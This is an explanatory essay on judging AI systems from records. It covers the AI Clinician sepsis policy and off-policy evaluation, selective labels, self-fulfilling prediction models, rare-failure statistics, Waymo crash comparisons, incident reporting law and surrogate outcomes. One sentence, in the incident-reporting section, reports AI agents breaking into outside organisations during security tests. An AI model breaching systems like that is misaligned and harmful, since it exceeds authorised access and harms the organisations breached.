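Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning on hospital records to look for better doses.

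The researchers started with 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston and trained the system on 80% of them. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, based on 48 measurements such as blood pressure and age, and sorted treatments into 25 combinations of doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Every four hours, the system chose the combination with the best estimated long-term result for the patient's state, among those that doctors had used reasonably often. The researchers chose 90-day survival because treatment that improves blood pressure or urine output in the short term can make survival worse, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

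The researchers then applied off-policy evaluation to 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The doctors' own policy scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician's scored 84.5. Imperial College London's announcement, written by Wighton, had the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, but the score, taken literally, implies a much larger gain than the headline suggests. Fewer than 10% of patients would die, even allowing for the slight discount on later outcomes, whereas 16.4% of these patients had died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to develop new treatments to reduce deaths from sepsis had failed for the previous 10 to 15 years. A gain this large from adjusting the doses of two existing treatments is a reason to examine the method closely.

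Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had already done that a few months earlier. They trained a similar policy on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients at a time. On average, only 25 of those patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

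One of the standard estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients who match that policy are those who never needed either treatment, and they were healthier to begin with. Weighting could correct the estimate if the records included very ill patients who went untreated, because those patients would get huge weights. But doctors rarely leave such patients untreated, and weighting can't make up for patients who aren't in the records.

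The same gap in the records can affect the policy itself. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which almost none had received, looked better by comparison. The policies were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the training on the same data but sorted patients into states from a different random start, the new policy matched the original on only 26% of treatments.

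The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided discarding so many records by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the 24 others 1% of the time. Every record then has some weight. But because the 1% is split among 24 treatments, a single disagreement between doctor and policy reduces a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. The estimate therefore still depends mostly on the patients whose doctors agreed with the policy.

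Komorowski and colleagues also offered as evidence that patients died least often when their doctors gave doses close to the AI Clinician's. Gottesman and colleagues showed that this kind of evidence is weak. They plotted death rates against the gap between given and recommended doses for their own policy, a policy of random doses, and a policy of no treatment. All three plots had the same shape, with the lowest death rate where the gap was smallest. Doctors give the largest doses to the patients most likely to die, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to be right.

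In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues replied to other critics, Jeter and colleagues, who had also found that never treating anyone scored better than the doctors. They answered that the estimate for never treating uses only the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors do, so it hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment. This is a fair answer to that criticism, but it doesn't show that 84.5 is correct. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That is reassuring for a single decision, but a choice that doctors make 5% of the time will almost never occur ten times in a row. They acknowledged that the main limitation was that they had tested the system only on past records, and said it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

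Researchers have since disagreed about whether to use off-policy evaluation for sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves it out, on the grounds that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would get a misleadingly high score. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports, among other measures, how often its policy agrees with doctors. This is easy to measure, but a policy that always agreed with doctors could not improve on their decisions.

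The newest attempt is *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to imitate doctors' choices among the 25 combinations of doses. For each decision, this model proposes several candidates, and a separate model trained on patients' outcomes picks one. Another language model writes a justification only after the choice is made, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the treatment. Choosing among a few imitations of doctors also keeps the policy near current practice. With two candidates, no treatment can become more than twice as likely at any one decision as it was under the imitation model. Over ten decisions, though, a whole course of treatment could still become up to 1,024 times as likely.

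On Boston patients kept out of training, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). This "doubly robust" estimate uses a model to predict outcomes and the weights to correct the model's errors. A second method, which relies on a fitted model alone, also gave the new policy a higher value. Both methods use the same records, so both would be wrong if doctors had reacted to something the records leave out. The interval accounts only for chance and would not reflect that error. Gottesman and colleagues also found that doubly robust estimates can be too high when the model's predictions are too high. Their own model gave its policy a value of about 70, on a scale where saving every patient would have scored about 50 for a stay of average length.

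Eight years after the AI Clinician, the best evidence for this kind of policy is still an estimate from old records, and Zhao's review reaches a similar conclusion about other medical decisions. Records can still help researchers choose which experiments to run. OVISS, a reinforcement learning study, used them to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin, and the trial in Utah and Idaho is testing the drug's timing.

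### Outcomes that never reach the record

Weighting can't help when the outcome is missing. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial and 70 of them (10%) fail to appear. Nobody can observe whether the 300 it detained would have appeared. Releasing everyone could have led to anywhere from 70 missed appearances (7%), if all 300 had appeared, to 370 (37%), if none had. Past decisions determine which cases have an outcome to learn from, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in 2017.

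A developer might train a model on the 700 and use it to predict how the other 300 would behave. But judges see things that aren't in the files, such as how a defendant acts in court. If they detained people partly for that reason, those 300 are riskier than released defendants with identical files, and the model will underestimate their risk. Differences between judges can help if the court assigns cases at random. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 60%, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for some people whom the strict judge would have detained. They don't show how the 10% whom even the lenient judge detains would have behaved.

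Censoring is different because the outcome does happen, but the record misses some or all of it. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated shop, when a product sells out, the sales record doesn't show how much more customers wanted to buy. The AI Clinician's second set of hospitals had no data on 90-day survival, so the researchers used deaths in hospital. Among the Boston patients, for whom they had both figures, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. Roughly two in five of the deaths happened after the patient left hospital, and a hospital's own records would have counted those patients as survivors. A policy trained to reduce deaths in hospital could score better by sending dying patients home sooner.

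Partial records are still useful if researchers treat them as partial. A patient whom a clinic last saw alive on day 30 survived at least 30 days, and standard statistical methods can use that fact without guessing what happened next. These methods usually assume that people who stop being tracked are like those who stay. That assumption often fails for health apps, where, as Zhao notes, a missing reply can mean that the person has lost interest. If the people who stop replying are those whom the app didn't help, the average health of the remaining users will rise even if nobody has become healthier.

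### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a medical forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, because it can change how doctors treat the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients by changing their treatment while its predictions appear to get better.

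Their example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects when treatment isn't worthwhile, so it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

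An example with invented numbers shows why the model still looks good. Suppose that of 100 patients with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment, and that of 100 with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to predict 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. If the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, survival with fast tumours drops to 20%, and 20 more people die.

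A common test of such a model is its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rose from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 afterwards, because the gap between the two groups widened in the direction the model predicted. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

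The opposite can happen too. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that works, fewer will have heart attacks, so the predictions will look worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting. In that setting, doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same.

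| Whom doctors treat once they use the model | If they used to treat everyone | If they used to treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Only patients with a good outlook | A rise in AUC means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
| Only patients at high risk | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

Real hospitals rarely fit these conditions, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others. The table is therefore less useful as a way to work out what the system caused than as a warning that a rise or fall in accuracy can mean different things.

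Calibration does get worse in the cancer example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it made no difference to patients' outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients whom treatment couldn't help. Poor calibration after launch can therefore be a sign of harm or a sign that treatment worked, as with the drug for heart attacks.

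Developers usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model, which would remove even that sign. A model retrained on the new cancer records would predict 60% and 20%. The hospital would still treat only patients with slow tumours, and every prediction would now be accurate. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues cite 2020 work by Perdomo and colleagues on what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the results of its own use, and when its performance stabilises. In the cancer example, performance stabilises after one round of retraining, with 20 unnecessary deaths in every 200 patients.

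*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could combine with selective labels. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, they stop receiving ECMO and more of them may die. The machines might later improve enough to save these patients, but the hospital couldn't learn this from its own records because it would no longer be giving them ECMO.

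To learn whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and comparing how the two groups' patients do. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is easier, but other treatments may have changed at the same time, and death rates may have been rising or falling already.

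## Rare failures and how much use it takes to count them

Random assignment deals with confounding, but a trial also needs enough bad outcomes to compare. The trial in the hospital example was only just large enough, even though more than one in ten patients had a bad outcome. Many of the failures people most want to prevent happen once in 10,000 uses, or once in 100 million miles. A developer may replace a system before its worst kind of failure has happened once.

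### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has answered 1,000 questions about drug doses without a dangerous mistake. It may never make one, or it may make one in every 2,000 answers and the hospital has been lucky. If each answer has the same probability p of being dangerous, and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in n answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls as p rises. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%, because with any higher failure rate such a clean record would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

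p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, an assistant that has given 1,000 clean answers could still be making up to three dangerous mistakes per 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 clean answers. A single mistake among n answers raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 answers to rule out the same rate.

The rule works only if future questions are like the past ones. A thousand questions from one ward about the same five drugs are poor evidence of how the model will do in a children's ward. The hospital also has to notice every mistake. If the developer updates the model, the clean record applies to the new version only if the update added no new way to fail.

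### Comparing two versions

More often, a developer wants to know whether a new version fails less than the old one. Researchers commonly plan such a comparison at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Each version then needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

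uses, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. If the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one half as often, n is about 470,000. The old version would fail about 47 times and the new one about 24 times, so the developer would run the systems almost a million times to collect around 70 failures. If the failure were ten times rarer, each version would need 4.7 million uses.

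Measuring people's preferences takes far less data than counting rare failures. To tell whether people choose the new version's answers 55% of the time or only 50%, a developer needs about 7.85 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² ≈ 780 comparisons, which ten labellers could finish in an afternoon. Fewer are needed because every comparison produces a winner, while 9,999 out of 10,000 uses of the old version pass without incident and provide very little information.

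Preference labels don't measure how often a system fails, and labellers might prefer the version that fails more often. Developers can supplement a small number of failures with judgements that are easy to collect, or with early warning signs such as near misses, as long as they have evidence that these predict the failures.

### Driverless cars

Cars are the best-documented case, because police have recorded crashes for decades and one company publishes how far its driverless cars travel. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that such cars are safe.

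Paddock and Kalra used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to the engineering news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than that. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles. She and Kalra therefore argued that test driving alone couldn't prove the vehicles safe before their release.

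Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They drove most of those miles in its taxi service, so the evidence about rare failures came from cars that were already carrying the public.

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. After the researchers removed these and any incidents that happened on private property, under manual control, or without a real crash, 736 remained.

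Most of these were trivial, because companies had to report almost any contact. Human drivers, by contrast, often don't report even real damage. The three researchers read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%. In 64 of these, a Waymo car was driving with no human at the wheel. For comparison, they used about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both datasets exclude motorways.

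Waymo's cars were in 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The table gives Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate, so a value below 1 is better than human.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Side or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
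| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

The overall result is far outside what chance could produce. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's side, which has only 64 crashes to the human side's 900,000. Only three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists, so its true rate for those could be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high. Nobody died in any of Waymo's crashes, but at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

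Judging which crashes were serious enough to count is the weakest step, but the reports allow a rough check on it. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers marked "no", 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. Teoh and colleagues take this to mean that their count is conservative. Applying those percentages to all 736 crashes, though, gives about 180 with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. The count looks about right, and an error of that size would barely affect a 68% reduction.

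### Which severities can be judged

Waymo's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*, covers five times as many miles. It compares the company's crashes up to June 2026 with a human benchmark for the same cities, again leaving out motorways. The crash counts in the rows below are derived from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exactly known.

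| Severity | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain any of these differences. The cities combined now have enough driving to judge injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries, provided the human benchmark is about right.

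Among individual cities, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35. That is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so Waymo's cars could still be worse than human drivers there.

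Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it doesn't give a separate figure for them. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, counting every one that involved a car, whoever caused it. Waymo would need to have had no more than one for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. It is reasonable to expect Waymo to have fewer fatal crashes if it has so few serious ones, but that is an inference from one kind of outcome to another.

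The extra miles also make it possible to compare particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65, which is much stronger evidence against a raised risk to cyclists than the IIHS data alone could give. The smallest clear reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Much of the risk in these crashes lies with the driver behind, who was usually human in the IIHS data.

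All these totals combine many versions of Waymo's software. The company points out that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each to compare. A new fault in the latest version could therefore go unnoticed in the totals for some time, and Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to catch such faults.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

In both comparisons, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the estimates of the human crash rate differ widely. For San Francisco, IIHS estimates that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

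Part of the gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo's benchmark assumes 147 crashes for every 100 that police record. This correction explains a factor of about 1.5 in the 5.3-fold gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

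Waymo's approach is closer to the right counterfactual, a person driving the same streets, but it involves more modelling by the company that benefits from the result. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. A crude test is to compare Waymo's own count of injury crashes in all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower IIHS figure for human drivers, 1.49. The cities and years don't match exactly, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The choice of benchmark affects how large Waymo's advantage is much more than whether it has one.

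People also disagree about which drivers to compare with. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive, but they say that a crash rate lower than people's doesn't by itself make a car "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

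*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, though the study was not independent of Waymo.

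Empty cars distort injury figures in Waymo's favour. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, whereas a human-driven car always contains someone who could be hurt. Jang measured the effect across several operators in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Among fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags in its cars go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply because it uses an outcome that doesn't depend on passengers.

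Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if the rates count different things. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

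### Who publishes the miles

None of this is possible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report their mileage and that only Waymo volunteers the figures. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 50 crashes that IIHS judged reportable or possibly reportable, against Waymo's 89. Without Cruise's mileage, we can't tell whether its crash rate was higher or lower than Waymo's.

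Jang tried to avoid the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for people, and the share involving no other vehicle was also smaller. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common by construction.

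The approach can include every operator, but it gives shares of crashes rather than crash rates. A company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same shares. In practice, the data came mostly from Waymo, which accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the broader of Jang's two definitions.

### Failures known only from reports

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven, and failures become known only when someone reports them. The AI Incident Database, opened in 2020, collects cases that people submit, mostly from news stories, and its editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to search the news for incidents involving AI and group articles about the same event. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths,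 serious injuries and some malfunctions that may involve their medical devices, including devices that use AI. Doctors and patients can also send in reports.

These collections are valuable for discovering what can go wrong. A single well-described case can show a hospital a danger it hadn't thought of. They can't show how often it happens, because

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

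and a database contains only the number on the left. Suppose people use a system a million times in its first year, it fails once in 10,000 uses, and they report 5% of the failures. That makes 100 failures and 5 reports. The next year they use it four million times, an update halves the failure rate, and press coverage leads people to report 10% of failures. There are now 200 failures and 20 reports. Reports have quadrupled although the system has become twice as reliable.

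In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Their mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million over the same period, so the crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Without the mileage, the crash counts would have suggested that the cars had become less safe.

The share of failures that people report depends on how visible a failure is and who stands to gain from reporting it. People notice a crashed car because it blocks the road. If an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan, the scan looks like any other clear one, and when the cancer appears a year later the doctor may not connect it with the tool. Journalists also favour stories about famous companies and dramatic harms, so small errors that waste an hour for each of thousands of people are likely to go unreported.

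Better record-keeping can make a company's products look less safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of this for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A manufacturer whose cars send back data learns about a crash almost immediately. Other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. The manufacturer that collects data will therefore probably report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

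A company's routines affect its records too. Jang found 791 crashes where only the driverless car was towed away, and 159 where only the other vehicle was. The driverless cars were often standing still when something hit them, so damage can't easily explain the difference. Operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, perhaps because of a broken sensor, so a researcher who measured severity by towing would overstate how bad the crashes were. Companies also write their own crash descriptions. Of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, at least 237 had a description that didn't mention the police.

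Two lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many are missing. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear in both, the second contains a fifth of the first one's cases. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, there are about 400 in total. This calculation assumes that the databases collect cases independently. Databases that both depend on the news will tend to include the same well-publicised cases, so the true total would probably be higher.

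A more reliable method is to search for failures. A hospital could have specialists re-examine 2,000 randomly chosen scans that an AI tool had marked as clear. The hospital would then have both the number of mistakes and the number of scans, without waiting for anyone to complain. Even if the specialists found no missed tumours, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 1,000 clear scans, by the rule of three.

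The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 also don't give a failure rate on their own. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security test, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. To calculate a rate from either case, we would need the number of comparable runs and some idea of how many breaches nobody noticed.

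### What companies must record

American law requires detailed reports on automated vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a company must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning about it if automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and if the crash

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
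- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car,
- set off an airbag, or
- led to a vehicle being towed away.

Companies must include crashes that only damage property in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or in some cases if it is less, such as when no other vehicle was involved. For driver-assistance systems, a tow or property damage alone doesn't require a report. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. The requirement lasts for three years from April 2025, when the order was issued.

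The new $1,000 threshold brings the reports closer to what police record about human drivers, but a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the rule change alone. The order still doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect monthly mileage for each location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. They also warn that reading every description by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

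The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale, and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disrupted critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU rules already require reports of injuries.

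Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

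Article 72 could lead providers to collect the missing counts of use, since they can hardly analyse a system's performance without knowing how often people use it. But neither article requires providers to publish those counts. A hospital choosing between two AI tools might learn that one had caused four serious incidents and the other had caused one, and still not know which fails more often.

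## Health effects and the early measures used in their place

The AI tool with the fewest serious incidents may still not make a hospital's patients healthier. To find out whether it does, the hospital would need to follow those patients, and the most important effects, such as fewer strokes and longer lives, can take years to appear. Researchers usually measure something earlier instead. How much they can learn from an early measure depends on how the tool's advice affects health.

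### From an answer to a longer life

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant about a patient with high blood pressure, and the assistant suggests a different pill. The suggestion can help only if the doctor prescribes the pill, the patient takes it, and her blood pressure falls. Even then, lowering blood pressure will prevent a stroke in only some patients.

| Link | What researchers could measure | When they would know | What else affects it |
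|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Whether experts rate the advice as correct | Minutes | How the doctor worded the question |
| Decision | Whether the doctor changes the prescription | The same day | The doctor's habits and workload |
| Treatment | Whether the patient takes the pill | Weeks | Price, side effects, forgetfulness |
| Symptoms and readings | Blood pressure | Weeks to months | Diet, stress, other medicines |
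| Survival | Strokes and deaths | Years | Age, other illnesses, luck |

The effect shrinks at each step between the assistant's advice and the patient's health. Suppose the assistant gives useful advice that the doctor wouldn't have thought of in 200 of 1,000 visits. Doctors follow it for 100 of those patients, 60 of them take the new pill, and it prevents a stroke within five years for one in 20 of those who take it. Experts who rated the answers would see an improvement in a fifth of all visits, but there would be only three fewer strokes. If 50 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise have had a stroke, a trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group, followed for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

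### Heart drugs that worked on the monitor

A surrogate is an early measure that researchers use to predict a later outcome. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and Meta similarly used clicks in place of purchases when purchases were too rare to train on. Surrogates can mislead, and the best-known example comes from heart medicine.

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, a philosophy paper, explains that doctors worried about these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs such as flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives.

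The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They gave 755 of them flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and the other 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat (95% interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

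The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The researchers then tested a third drug, ethmozine, and stopped that trial too, in 1992, because of extra deaths and cardiac arrests. Without a placebo group, a doctor treating such patients would have seen better heart tracings and some deaths, which are not surprising after a heart attack.

### The condition for trusting a surrogate

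The statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition for a reliable surrogate in 1989:

P(late outcome | early measure, starting condition, treatment) = P(late outcome | early measure, starting condition)

For an early measure to stand in for a later outcome, learning which treatment a patient received must not change researchers' estimate of that outcome once they know her starting condition and early measure. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) breaks this into two requirements. The treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early measure, and nothing unrecorded may influence both the measure and the outcome.

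Some invented numbers illustrate how each requirement can fail. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients with few. Someone who trusted the surrogate would expect a drug that removes the extra beats to cut deaths from 10% to 4%. But if scars on the heart cause both the extra beats and the deaths, the drug leaves the scars in place and 10% still die. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in another 15% of patients, 25% die. In all three cases, the heart monitor would show that the extra beats were gone.

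This condition is harder to meet for AI assistants than for most drugs, because assistants can affect health in so many ways. An assistant might lower a patient's blood pressure by reminding her to take her pills, but also persuade her that her chest pain doesn't need a doctor. Measuring only her blood pressure would miss that danger.

### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

One response is to use more early measures, since several are more likely than one to capture everything the treatment does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed this idea into a method called the surrogate index. It combines a short trial with older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome:

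index = average late outcome in the old records, among people with the same early measures and starting condition

estimated long-term effect = average index with the system − average index without it

Suppose a hospital runs a six-month trial of a blood pressure assistant and wants to know the assistant's effect on strokes over five years. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, leave out differences in the patients' starting condition.

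| After six months | Strokes within five years, from old records | Share of patients with the assistant | Share of patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, taking pills | 2% | 50% | 30% |
| Normal blood pressure, not taking pills | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| High blood pressure, taking pills | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| High blood pressure, not taking pills | 8% | 20% | 40% |

The average stroke rate, weighted by the share of patients in each row, is 4.0% with the assistant and 5.2% without it. The hospital would estimate that the assistant prevents 1.2 strokes per hundred patients, four and a half years before it could count the strokes.

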